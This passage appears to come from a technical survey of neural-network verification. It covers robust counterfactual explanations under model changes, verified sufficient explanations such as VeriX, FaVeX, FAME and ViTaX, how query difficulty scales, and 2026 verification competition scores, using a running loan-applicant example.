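Suppose the bank's training data contain accepted applicants at (0.7, 0.85) and (0.8, 0.9). The first is closer to the applicant at (0.3, 0.6), but its lowest score at Δ = 0.02 is −0.031, so it fails. The second passes, with a lowest score of 0.113. Moving from the second point back towards the applicant, in steps of 5% of the distance between them, leads to (0.75, 0.87), which is at a distance of 0.45 from her.

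RNCE is sound because it returns only points that have passed the test. It is complete if at least one training example in the desired class is Δ-robust, meaning that it then finds a robust counterfactual, though not necessarily the nearest. In the example, the nearest one is only 0.341 away, but it does not lie on the line between the two applicants.

Jiang and colleagues also describe a simpler procedure that works with existing counterfactual methods. It tests the counterfactual that a method returns and, if the test fails, uses the method to generate a more distant one. The procedure is incomplete because it stops after a set number of attempts. In their experiments, it always succeeded with counterfactuals from a mixed-integer solver but often failed at larger values of Δ with those from a gradient method.

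### PROPLACE

PROPLACE, from the 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues, looks for the nearest robust counterfactual within a plausible region. It uses the same loop as the exact search for noise-robust counterfactuals, but collects altered networks instead of offsets:

1. **Region.** Find the k nearest training examples that are Δ-robust. The search region is their convex hull together with the factual input, meaning every weighted average of these points.
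2. **Search.** Find the point in the region nearest to the factual input that every network on a list accepts. At first, the list contains only the original network.
3. **Check.** Find the altered network within Δ that gives this point the lowest score. If the score is at least 0, return the point.
4. **Learn.** Otherwise, add that network to the list and search again.

If the region is the whole unit square, the first search for the loan applicant returns (0.6, 0.9). The worst altered network has weights of 0.98 and a bias of −1.02 in the first neuron, an output weight of 0.98 and a final constant of −0.52. It gives the point a score of −0.079. The second search also requires this network's score to be at least 0, which means x1 + x2 must be at least 1.582, and it returns about (0.641, 0.941). The same altered network is still the worst, but its score is now 0, so the loop ends.

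Like RNCE, PROPLACE is sound and complete if at least one training example is Δ-robust. Such an example is a valid answer inside the region, so a solution always exists. The loop terminates for the same reason as the loop for noise, in fewer than (2RL/t + 1)^d rounds, where R is the radius of a ball around the region, L the Lipschitz constant, t the tolerance and d the number of features.

The convex hull makes the counterfactual more realistic but doesn't guarantee realism, because an average of several real applicants may describe a person who could not exist. Jiang and colleagues used four datasets about income, credit and criminal justice to measure how isolated each counterfactual was from real data, on a scale where 1 is normal and values above 1.5 indicate an outlier. PROPLACE scored between 1.04 and 1.24, while a method that used the same robustness test but minimised distance alone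 scored between 1.69 and 2.48. The second method's counterfactuals were clearly closer to the original inputs on two of the datasets and about as far away as PROPLACE's on the other two.

### Choosing Δ

A bank that only fine-tunes its network on new data can measure how far the parameters move and set Δ accordingly. In the RNCE study, Jiang and colleagues found parameter changes from 0 to about 0.3, depending on the dataset and the amount of new data.

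This doesn't work for a network that the bank retrains from scratch. For example, swapping the two hidden neurons of the loan network leaves every decision unchanged but moves one of the weights by 2. If Δ were set to 2 to allow for this, no counterfactual would be robust. Jiang and colleagues suggest retraining several networks and raising Δ until all the counterfactuals for a validation set remain valid on them. Surprisingly small values of Δ were enough, about as large as the changes from fine-tuning on 2% of the new data.

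Δ is then a setting that happens to work. The certificate still covers only parameter changes of up to Δ, and the counterfactuals' survival under retraining has been observed only on the networks tested. Similarly, all of PROPLACE's counterfactuals remained valid on 20 retrained networks per dataset, but the researchers had tuned every method in the comparison to maximise the share that remained valid.

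### A finite set of models

Networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights often have the same accuracy but give different predictions for the same person. Researchers call this model multiplicity. In *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity* (2023), Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani trained five such networks on a credit dataset. Only 19.6% of the counterfactuals from one existing method were valid on all five.

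If the bank can list the networks it might use, a standard verifier can find a counterfactual for which every network gives the desired class. Leofante and colleagues combine the networks into a product network, which passes the same input through all of them. Extra layers at the end turn this requirement into a condition on the combined output. The result is an ordinary reachability query with fixed weights. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a user declare the networks separately instead of combining them.

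Suppose the bank has a second loan network that ends in −0.55 instead of −0.5. The nearest counterfactual that both networks accept is (0.625, 0.925), where the first outputs 0.05 and the second outputs 0.

Leofante and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a counterfactual exists is NP-complete, as it is for one network, because the product network grows only in proportion to the number of networks. The result extends to networks with different architectures, as long as they are all piecewise linear, whereas an interval network cannot cover a change of architecture.

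The researchers tested networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons, using only people whom all the networks classified the same way, and found a robust counterfactual for each person. On the credit data, computing one explanation for 50 networks took about 12 seconds on an ordinary PC. The extra distance was small. On a diabetes dataset, the average L1 distance rose from 0.90 for two networks to 1.09 for five.

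The guarantee is exact for the networks on the list, but the bank's next network will probably not be one of them.

### Sampling altered networks with APΔS

An exact certificate can be slow to compute, and it is impossible if even one altered network rejects the counterfactual. Marzari and colleagues therefore propose APΔS, which randomly draws 1,378 sets of parameters from the box around the original ones and runs the counterfactual through each resulting network. If all of them accept it, the formula for randomly tested inputs also applies here and gives 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of the networks in the box reject it.

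APΔS uses this test to estimate how much change a counterfactual can tolerate. It starts with Δ = 0.0001, doubles Δ until the counterfactual fails on at least one network in the sample, and then bisects. Because it only runs the network forwards, it works with any architecture. In 2025, Marzari and colleagues applied it to transformers for tabular data.

The guarantee covers only a share of the networks in the box, so others may still reject the counterfactual. At Δ = 0.02, for example, the worst score at (0.635, 0.935) is −0.012, so this point is not Δ-robust. But fewer than one in 10,000 of the networks in the box reject it, so a sample of 1,378 would usually miss them all. A bank could reasonably accept that risk if retraining drew its next network at random from the box. Because retraining does not, the guarantee does not give the probability that the next network will accept the applicant.

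Allowing a few failures produces counterfactuals closer to the original input. On a diabetes dataset, the average L1 distance was 0.077 with APΔS and 0.212 with the exact test. Marzari and colleagues also retrained one network per dataset on more data. Some parameters changed far more than the certificates allowed, but all the exactly certified counterfactuals remained valid. So did all those from APΔS on three datasets and 94% on the fourth. They conclude that worst-case certificates may be stricter than necessary, but one retrained network per dataset is little evidence for this.

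### Bayesian and ensemble methods

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and new data change this distribution. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, search for counterfactuals to which the network gives a high average probability of the desired class, with little variation across the distribution. If this average is p before an update, they prove that afterwards it is at least

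p − 2√(D/2),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new distribution differs from the old one. For a counterfactual with p = 0.95 to stay above 0.5, D must be at most about 0.101. The bound is looser than it needs to be. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the same argument works without the factor of 2.

In one test on medical data, Duell and Fan trained a model on 95% of the examples, then added another 1% and updated only the last layer, with a very small learning rate. The bound guaranteed a probability of at least 0.972, and the actual value was 0.998. They report that larger updates soon make the bound meaningless. The bank also can't compute D until it retrains, so it can't promise the applicant a figure in advance unless it commits to keeping D small.

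In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) train an ensemble of 40 networks, each on a different random resample of the data. They measure agreement on each training example by averaging the probabilities that the networks give to the desired class. A generative model then learns what typical examples look like at each level of agreement. To explain a decision, they use a gradient search to look for a nearby typical point where agreement is at least γ, a level the user chooses.

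On the HELOC loan data, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the share of new networks that accepted the counterfactual from 92.9% to 97.7%, and the average L1 distance from 2.2 to 3.2. The method has no formal guarantee, because the generative model's estimate of where the networks agree may be wrong.

### Do the guarantees carry over to retraining?

Studies of these methods usually test each one on the kind of change it was designed for, so their results are hard to compare. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (September 2026) tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones on the same altered networks. They trained five networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons on each of four datasets, which covered breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and HELOC loans. Each method produced one counterfactual per rejected input, for up to 250 inputs per network.

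The researchers then altered each network in eight ways, with 25 versions of each, and checked which counterfactuals remained valid. No method had access to these versions when it generated its counterfactuals. They also measured how many predictions on the test data each kind of change altered:

| Change to the network | Predictions altered |
|---|---|
| Training on a random resample of the data (bootstrap) | 4.92% |
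| Different number or width of layers | 4.69% |
| New random starting weights | 4.57% |
| Flipping 1–10% of the training labels | 3.69% |
| Different training settings | 3.10% |
| Adding training data | 2.18% |
| Deleting 1–10% of the training data | 1.87% |
| Random parameter changes of at most 0.05 | 0.95% |

RNCE and APΔS give guarantees only for bounded parameter changes, the type of change that altered the fewest predictions. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived bounded changes, but only 11% survived new starting weights and 16% survived a new architecture. RNCE's survival rate was at least 95% for every type of change on every dataset.

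APΔS's certificate covers random parameter changes within a radius that Kostrzewa and Zięba had measured from small updates, about 0.0075 on the breast cancer data. It does not cover a network trained from new starting weights, so the first result does not refute it. The 6% failure rate under bounded changes is also consistent with the certificate, because some of the test changes were as large as 0.05. The second result does not extend RNCE's certificate.

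RNCE's certificate covers changes of up to 0.005. Its counterfactuals survived retraining partly because they come from the training data and tend to lie well inside the accepted region. When the nearest accepted training example was chosen with no robustness test, 94.8% of counterfactuals survived on the breast cancer data, but only 82% to 86% did on the other three datasets. Kostrzewa and Zięba point out that another way of retraining could invalidate many of RNCE's counterfactuals without contradicting the certificate.

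A larger radius would not solve the problem. The researchers also measured the radius for APΔS between networks with different starting weights and got values from 0.62 to 0.96. In a small test with these values, APΔS found no counterfactual for any input. The networks made similar predictions, but their parameters were too far apart for a box around one to be useful.

A search that keeps whichever candidate passes a random test can also overstate the confidence in that candidate. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore checked APΔS's final counterfactuals on a fresh sample of networks. Depending on the dataset, 78% to 99% of the requests ended with a counterfactual that passed.

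### The cost in distance

The most robust methods required larger changes from the applicant. The table below gives the average survival rate over all eight kinds of change to the model, and the average distance. The distance is the mean change per feature, relative to how much that feature typically varies in the data.

| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
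| APΔS | 58.5% at 0.69 | 83.5% at 0.28 | 95.7% at 0.24 | 94.7% at 0.36 |
| Nearest accepted example | 94.8% at 1.55 | 85.9% at 1.20 | 82.0% at 0.72 | 83.1% at 0.86 |
| RNCE | 98.5% at 1.57 | 97.9% at 1.34 | 98.9% at 0.86 | 99.2% at 0.95 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% at 1.86 | 99.3% at 1.13 | 97.1% at 0.53 | 97.8% at 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9% at 1.92 | 100.0% at 1.36 | 99.9% at 0.80 | 100.0% at 0.96 |
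| RobX, strict | 100.0% at 2.62 | 100.0% at 2.32 | 100.0% at 1.30 | 100.0% at 1.37 |

BetaRCE tests candidate counterfactuals on a set of retrained networks and gives a statistical guarantee for the kind of retraining that produced those networks. RobX checks that the original network's outputs are confident and similar at random points around the candidate. If they aren't, it moves the candidate towards a training example that passes this check. RobX gives no guarantee for altered networks.

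On the HELOC data, RNCE's counterfactuals were about 2.6 times as far from the original input as those of APΔS, and survived 99.2% of model changes, compared with 94.7% for APΔS. An applicant might not think that difference is worth so much more effort. On the breast cancer data, where APΔS's survival rate was only 58.5%, the extra distance raised the survival rate much more.

For a bank that retrains from scratch, RNCE's certificate adds little to these figures. On three of the datasets, counterfactuals from RobX's balanced setting survived retraining slightly more often than RNCE's at a similar distance, and BetaRCE's guarantee is closer to what such a bank needs. The certificate is more useful to a bank that fine-tunes its network and can keep every parameter within Δ of its old value. That bank can check the limit after each update and honour its earlier advice as long as the parameters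 stay within it.

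## How do verifiers show which input features fix a decision?

A rejected applicant can learn from a counterfactual what to change, but she may also want to know which facts about her led to the rejection. One answer is a sufficient explanation, a set of features whose current values are enough to keep the decision the same however the other features vary within a stated range. Some researchers call it an abductive explanation or a robust explanation.

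For an input x, a set of features S and a radius ε, S is sufficient if the network gives x' the same class as x for every x' with

x'ᵢ = xᵢ for i in S, and |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i.

Checking whether a set S of features is sufficient takes one local-robustness query, in which each feature in S has equal lower and upper bounds. The set of all features is always sufficient because no feature can then vary, so the aim is to find a small sufficient set.

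Suppose both inputs of the loan network can take any value from 0 to 1. For the applicant at (0.3, 0.6), x1 alone is sufficient, because her score is at most −0.2 whatever x2 is. But x2 alone is not sufficient, because the network accepts (0.75, 0.6).

### The deletion algorithm in VeriX

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, present a tool that finds sufficient explanations by calling an existing verifier repeatedly. The tool, VeriX, starts with every feature fixed and goes through them one at a time:

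1. Let the next feature vary, together with all the features freed so far.
2. Ask the verifier whether the classification can change.
3. If the answer is unsat, leave the feature free for the rest of the run.
4. If the answer is sat, fix the feature again, add it to the explanation and store the witness.

For the loan applicant, suppose VeriX starts with x2. The first query is unsat, so x2 stays free. The second query lets both features vary and is sat, so x1 goes into the explanation. VeriX always makes n queries for an input with n features.

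Each stored witness is a counterfactual, so the user gets one for every feature in the explanation without extra computation. The counterfactual may be far from the factual input, because the search also changes the features that VeriX has already freed.

If the verifier answers every query, the explanation that VeriX returns is subset-minimal, meaning that no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. A smaller explanation may still exist. For example, suppose another bank adds up separate contributions from income, savings and debts, and an applicant's score is 0.5 too low. Within the chosen range, changing income can raise the score by at most 0.4, changing savings by 0.25 and changing debts by 0.2. Fixing savings and debts together guarantees the decision, and neither can be dropped, but fixing income alone also guarantees it because savings and debts can add at most 0.45.

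If VeriX starts with income, it can free it, since 0.4 is not enough for acceptance. Also freeing either of the other two features would bring the total above 0.5, so the explanation is savings and debts. If VeriX starts with debts and savings, it can free both, because they add up to only 0.45. The explanation is then income alone. Both explanations are subset-minimal, but only the second is the smallest possible.

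VeriX uses a rule of thumb to choose the order in which it checks pixels. It changes each pixel separately, measures how much the network's confidence falls, and starts with the pixels that lower it least. Wu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits of 784 pixels, letting each free pixel vary by 5% of its range. The explanations contained 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 when the order was random. Finding an explanation that is guaranteed to be the smallest is much harder, and for a general network it can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features.

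### Sufficient and contrastive explanations

The earlier unsat answer, which showed that the applicant cannot get the loan by changing x2 alone, also proves that x1 is sufficient to fix the decision.

A set of features is contrastive if changing them, with all the others fixed, can change the decision. For any network and any set of features S, a verifier can check whether the decision can change when only the features outside S vary. An unsat result means that S is sufficient to fix the decision, while a sat result means that the features outside S are contrastive.

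A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. Suppose S is sufficient but shares no feature with some contrastive set C. Then changing the features in C could change the decision while S stayed fixed, so S would not be sufficient. Conversely, if S shares a feature with every contrastive set, the set of features outside S cannot be contrastive, so S is sufficient. By the same argument, a set is contrastive exactly when it shares at least one feature with every sufficient set.

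At the bank that adds up contributions, the applicant can be accepted by changing income and savings, or income and debts, but not by changing any single feature. Income belongs to both pairs, so it is a sufficient explanation by itself. Savings and debts together also include one feature from each pair, so they are the other subset-minimal explanation.

A user who has found all the subset-minimal contrastive sets can find the smallest sufficient explanation without further queries, by looking for the smallest set of features that overlaps with each of them. Wu and colleagues note that such methods often require too much computation for large models with many inputs.

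### Timeouts and FaVeX

If the verifier times out, it has not shown that the feature is irrelevant, so VeriX must keep the feature. The explanation is still sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary. Wu and colleagues measured this effect on size by replacing their complete verifier with one that only propagates bounds. On the digits, the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the average time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. On traffic signs, where pixels could vary by only 0.5%, the explanations grew much less, from 357 to 385 pixels, because bounds alone were usually enough.

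On larger networks, every feature in an explanation may be there because a query timed out. De Palma and colleagues computed explanations for a three-layer convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits, with a radius of 0.25 and a limit of 60 seconds per query. Over the first ten test images, the average explanation contained 248 pixels and took 2,690 seconds to compute. The verifier did not find a counterfactual for any of these pixels, so it could not show that the explanation needed them.

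The researchers therefore propose a different definition, the verifier-optimal robust explanation. It divides the features into those the verifier proved irrelevant, those for which it found a counterfactual, and those it could not decide. The explanation consists of the last two groups, and the user can see which group each feature is in. The undecided features can still vary in later queries, whereas the standard method fixes them. This gives attacks a larger set of inputs to search, and a query ends as soon as an attack succeeds.

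With the new definition, the average time on the same ten images fell from 2,690 to 613 seconds, and the number of pixels with a counterfactual rose from 0 to 160. The explanations were slightly larger, at 255 pixels, of which 94 were undecided. The researchers used their own algorithm, FaVeX, for both definitions, so the improvement comes from the new definition.

These 160 counterfactuals are weaker evidence than those from VeriX. In VeriX, a counterfactual changes only the feature in question and features already proved irrelevant, which shows that the feature in question is necessary to the explanation. A FaVeX counterfactual may also change undecided features, which may cause the new classification. De Palma and colleagues give an example with nine features in which the standard method proves the eighth feature irrelevant. Under the new definition, the undecided seventh feature may vary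 too, and the verifier finds a counterfactual for the eighth.

FaVeX also reduces the time spent on queries. It bounds how close varying each feature alone can bring the network to a different classification, and ranks the features by this bound. Like VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, it then tests the features in batches, starting with the safest. If a query that frees a whole batch is unsat, the explanation can leave out every feature in that batch. Otherwise, FaVeX halves the batch and tries again.

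Once FaVeX reaches a single feature that it cannot free, it tests the remaining features one at a time, because further batches would probably fail and halving them would waste queries. For the same reason, a batch query gets only a tenth of the usual time limit.

Successive queries usually differ by only one feature, so FaVeX reuses earlier work. It saves the cases that branch and bound reached in one query and starts the next query from them. It also starts each new attack from the point the previous attack reached, and changes only the newly freed features.

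On a small network for traffic signs, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, these changes had the following effect on the average time over 100 images:

| Method | Time per explanation |
|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 688 s |
| Batches only | 477 s |
| Batches and saved cases | 275 s |
| Batches, saved cases and the faster attack | 55 s |
| FaVeX, which also stops batching after the first failure | 30 s |

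The gains were smaller on the three-layer digit network. Under the new definition, testing features one at a time took 1,165 seconds, testing them in batches took 1,027, and FaVeX took 613. Saving cases did not help, and De Palma and colleagues suggest this is because, with so many neurons, a split useful for one query is unlikely to be useful for the next.

They also tested a seven-layer network with about 230,000 neurons, but on only three images of digits. The new definition cut the average time from 14,318 to 4,447 seconds, and the number of pixels with a counterfactual rose from 0 to 207. The explanations contained 457 pixels on average, more than half of an image.

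### Smaller networks, shared bounds and additive models

A verifier can also answer the queries on a simplified network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave similarly on the inputs in question. The smaller network outputs a range of scores for each class, wide enough to cover the error from merging. If the predicted class's lowest score is at least as high as every other class's highest score, the set of fixed features is sufficient for the original network too.

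If the ranges overlap, the method runs a counterexample from the smaller network through the original network. If the original also changes its classification, the feature belongs in the explanation. Otherwise, the merging caused the counterexample, so the method splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the query.

This method ends with the same subset-minimal explanation as plain deletion in the same order. It needs more queries, one per feature plus one for each refinement, but many of them run on a much smaller network. Over 100 images per dataset, Bassan and colleagues found that it took between 36% and 56% less time. For handwritten digits, the average time fell from 208 to 122 seconds.

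*FAME* presents a method that frees many features at once, without first choosing an order. It uses a linear bound on the output, in which the effects of different features can be added up. An unsat answer for each feature alone does not show that the features can be freed together. At radius 0.3, for example, changing only x1 or only x2 cannot get the loan applicant accepted, but changing both can.

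For the loan network at radius 0.28, the CROWN bound is

y ≤ 0.643x1 + 0.179x2 − 0.44.

At the applicant's own values, the right-hand side is −0.14. Letting x1 vary can add 0.18, and letting x2 vary can add 0.05. FAME can therefore free x2 but not x1. It then recomputes the bounds, frees any further features they allow, and tests the remaining ones individually. When both inputs vary, the bound is 0.09, so x1 stays in the explanation.

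An exact verifier would have freed x1 too, because the rejection is robust at this radius. FAME's explanations are always sufficient, but they are minimal only relative to the bounds it uses. A user who wants a truly subset-minimal explanation can run VeriX+ on the result.

On a convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME's explanations averaged 322 pixels and took 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels and 185 seconds for VeriX+ alone. On a fully connected network for the same task, FAME was again faster, but its explanations were larger, at 333 pixels compared with 313. Running VeriX+ on FAME's explanations afterwards barely reduced them, so both methods ended with subset-minimal explanations, but of different sizes.

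To guarantee the smallest explanation at a reasonable cost, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, restrict the type of network. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn).

The example with income, savings and debts has this form. The loan network doesn't, because each of its neurons combines both inputs.

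The algorithm first uses a verifier on each small network to estimate how far that feature can move the score towards the other decision. It makes these estimates only as precise as it needs to rank the features. It then frees the features in order, starting with those that have the smallest effects. In the example, it frees debts and savings, and income stays fixed.

This order gives the smallest explanation because the first k features in the ranking have the smallest combined effect of any k features. If freeing those k could change the decision, so could freeing any other k. The algorithm can therefore use binary search to find how many features it can free, which takes about log₂ n queries on the whole model.

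On a breast cancer dataset, the smallest explanations contained 4 features on average and took 36 seconds to find. Plain deletion took more than ten minutes and gave explanations of about 16 features. On the HELOC loan data, the new algorithm's explanations averaged 5.6 features and took 318 seconds, while deletion in order of sensitivity averaged 9.5 features and took 250 seconds. The preliminary ranking can therefore take more time than the binary search saves.

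| Method | What it proves about the explanation | Queries for n features |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (VeriX) | Sufficient, and subset-minimal if no query times out | n |
| Abstraction and refinement | The same as deletion | n plus the number of refinements, many on smaller networks |
| FAME | Sufficient, and minimal with respect to its bounds | No exact queries, but repeated bound computations that each cover many features |
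| Additive models | Sufficient, and the smallest possible | About log₂ n on the whole model, after queries on the small networks |

### ViTaX and a named alternative

The explanations described so far rule out a change to any other class. Wang and colleagues' method, ViTaX, covers only a change to one class that the user chooses, such as from a stop sign to a 60 km/h speed limit.

ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score of the named class t. It then looks for the longest list, starting from the top of the ranking, that can vary by ε without bringing t level with the original class y. Its condition is

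lowest score of y > highest score of t.

Letting more pixels vary can only widen the range of possible scores, so if a list of varying pixels fails, every longer list that extends it fails too. ViTaX can therefore use binary search, which needs about ten queries for an image of 784 pixels, whereas VeriX needs 784.

ViTaX returns features that may vary, whereas a sufficient explanation, such as VeriX's, consists of the features that must stay fixed. For example, if the image shows a "go straight ahead" sign and the user names "turn right" or "turn left" as the alternative, ViTaX marks the side of the arrow's shaft where the arrowhead for that turn would appear. The certificate guarantees that changing these pixels by up to ε, in any direction, won't make the network classify the image as the named sign.

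This condition does not rule out a change to a third class. Suppose that as the chosen pixels of a stop sign vary, the score for "stop" stays between 0.5 and 0.7, the score for "60 km/h" stays below 0.4, and the score for "no passing" can reach 0.9. The condition holds because 0.5 is greater than 0.4, so the certificate shows that the network will not mistake the stop sign for a 60 km/h sign. But the network still misclassifies it as "no passing" at the input where that class scores 0.9.

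ViTaX has an optional condition that closes this gap by requiring t's highest score to exceed the highest score of every other class except y. Since t's highest score is below y's lowest, those classes also stay below y. Wang and colleagues did not use the condition in their evaluation because it can be too restrictive when several classes have similar scores. A user who wants to rule out every other class could instead require y to outscore each of them, which is ordinary local robustness for the chosen pixels. The problem does not arise when there are only two classes, as in the loan network.

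In tests on 100 images per dataset, ViTaX took 12 seconds per digit and 47 per traffic sign, compared with 700 and 1,536 for VeriX. However, the tools solve different problems, since ViTaX has to exclude only one class and stops at the first list it cannot extend.

The researchers also count a shorter list of pixels as a better explanation because, they argue, it isolates the weak point more precisely. But a shorter list also means that the certificate covers fewer changes. On a small digit network, an approximate verifier could prove less than an exact one, so its lists were shorter (111 pixels on average, compared with 130) and it scored better by this measure.

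For larger networks, Wang and colleagues used CP-Star, a method from work on probabilistic robustness analysis. Those results probably carry a statistical guarantee rather than a proof about every input.

### Are sufficient features a useful explanation?

The main argument for verified explanations is that unverified ones are often wrong. Wu and colleagues give the example of a tool that diagnoses skin conditions. If its explanation lists only the patient's lesions, but patients with similar lesions and different skin tones get different diagnoses, the explanation hides a bias. A verifier would find such a case if the query allowed skin tone to vary.

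Heuristic methods often make this kind of mistake. In the 2025 study by Bassan and colleagues, explanations from two popular methods, Anchors and SIS, were sufficient for at most 25% of the images in any dataset. This worst-case test is strict for Anchors, which aims only for features that are sufficient with high probability. But sampling also did badly on additive models. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, only 31% of the resulting explanations on a credit dataset and 25% on HELOC later passed a verifier's check.

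A correct explanation can still depend heavily on the radius. For the loan applicant, the subset-minimal explanations are as follows:

| Radius | Features that must stay fixed |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | None |
| From 0.3 to just below 0.45 | Either x1 or x2 |
| 0.45 or more | x1 |

At a radius of 0.35, the order in which VeriX tests the features determines which one the bank reports. Both explanations are correct, but they could leave the applicant with very different ideas about the rejection. A bank that wanted to draw attention away from x1 could choose this radius and report x2. A fairness check therefore cannot rely on a protected feature's absence from one explanation, because the feature may appear in another equally valid one.

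Wu and colleagues found the same dependence on images. For a picture of a zero, every pixel was irrelevant when pixels could vary by 1%, so the explanation was empty. With a large radius, almost every pixel may have to stay fixed. They suggest colouring each pixel according to the radius at which VeriX finds it irrelevant, so that users can see how the explanation changes with the radius and choose one that suits their purpose.

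Image explanations can also be hard to interpret. VeriX's explanation for a handwritten two included parts of the black background as well as the strokes. Those parts of the background can affect the network's decision because white pixels there could turn the two into another digit, but many people would look only at the strokes. A list of hundreds of pixels also doesn't show how they work together. Loan data have fewer features, so the lists are shorter, but the applicant learns only that x1 fixes the rejection. She needs a counterfactual to learn that she has to raise x1 to 0.75.

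*FAME* treats a smaller explanation as strictly better, as long as it is still sufficient. De Palma and colleagues accept slightly larger explanations because they consider it more informative to separate pixels with counterfactuals from undecided ones. The main experiments in both works measure only size, running time and the number of counterfactuals found, so they don't show which approach helps people more. A test with loan applicants could show whether a sufficient explanation helps them understand a rejection, or predict how the bank would treat a similar application.

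## How large a network can these methods handle?

An explanation can take hundreds of queries, so its cost depends heavily on how hard each query is. The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to this. The networks that Ladner and colleagues used in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and some of the smallest were among the hardest to verify:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN (1st) | Solved by PyRAT (3rd) |
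|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Two-level lattices | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

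On the drone controller, only the top two tools solved more than nine of the 80 queries. On VGG-16, which has half a million times as many parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 15 of the 18 queries in 9 to 26 seconds each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. Some queries about the aircraft networks originally took days. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved many queries about these networks in about two seconds each.

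### What makes a query hard

VGG-16 can be easy to verify because some queries change only a single pixel. Its filters cover patches of 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel affects 9 of the 50,176 positions in the first layer and 25 in the second. The neurons at all other positions keep their exact values, and many of those affected change too little to switch on or off, so the verifier has few unstable neurons to handle. Other queries change all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues don't list how many pixels each query changes, but the three slow ones probably change many.

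A larger input set makes more neurons unstable and also loosens the bounds on each of them. For the loan applicant at (0.3, 0.6), this happens as the radius grows:

| Radius | Unstable neurons | CROWN's upper bound on y | True maximum of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −0.15 | −0.2 |
| 0.28 | 2 | 0.09 | −0.04 |

For any radius r between 0.15 and 0.3, the bound is 3r − 0.75 and the true maximum is 2r − 0.6. The bound alone therefore proves the rejection robust at any radius below 0.25. From 0.25 to just below 0.3 the rejection is still robust, but the verifier has to split cases to prove it.

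This makes distant counterfactuals take a lot of computation to find. An engineer checking robustness can choose a small radius, at which most neurons are stable, but a search for the nearest counterfactual has to expand the box until it reaches an input with the other classification. Bisection then tests radii just below that distance, where the verifier must prove unsat even though the highest score in the box is very close to the threshold. At radius 0.299, for example, the highest score is only 0.002 below the threshold.

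Splitting the input box is practical only when a network has few inputs. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, but only two inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved each query about the largest one in less than eight seconds. A network that classifies CIFAR-100 images has 3,072 inputs, so a verifier has to split on neurons instead.

Deeper networks require more computation for two reasons. First, CROWN bounds a neuron by working back through all the layers before it. If all layers have the same width, a network with twice as many layers takes about four times as much work. Second, loose bounds in one layer make the next layer look less stable than it is. Suppose the loan network's output y fed into another ReLU neuron. At radius 0.28, y is always negative, so this neuron would always be off. But CROWN's bound allows y to reach 0.09, so the verifier would treat the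 neuron as unstable and add a third relaxation.

### Scores in the 2026 competition

The competition's organisers ran all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and each team chose whether to use a GPU. Whoever proposed a benchmark set the time limit for each query, and the limits for a benchmark normally totalled at most six hours. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the teams voted for it. This produced 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries about 467 networks.

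The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get proportional scores, so the maximum total is 2,400. This prevents benchmarks with many queries from dominating the ranking. If every query counted equally, the 1,080 queries about sentence classification would make up almost a third of the result.

| Tool | Score | Queries solved | Sat | Unsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
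| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 963 | 1,028 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 898 | 878 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 |

α,β-CROWN scored 100 on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Vibecheck, built in two months mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, came within 3% of α,β-CROWN's total. Its largest deficit relative to the winner was on traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are almost all 1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found 36 witnesses among the 45 queries about these networks and Vibecheck found 22, but no tool proved a single one of the queries unsat.

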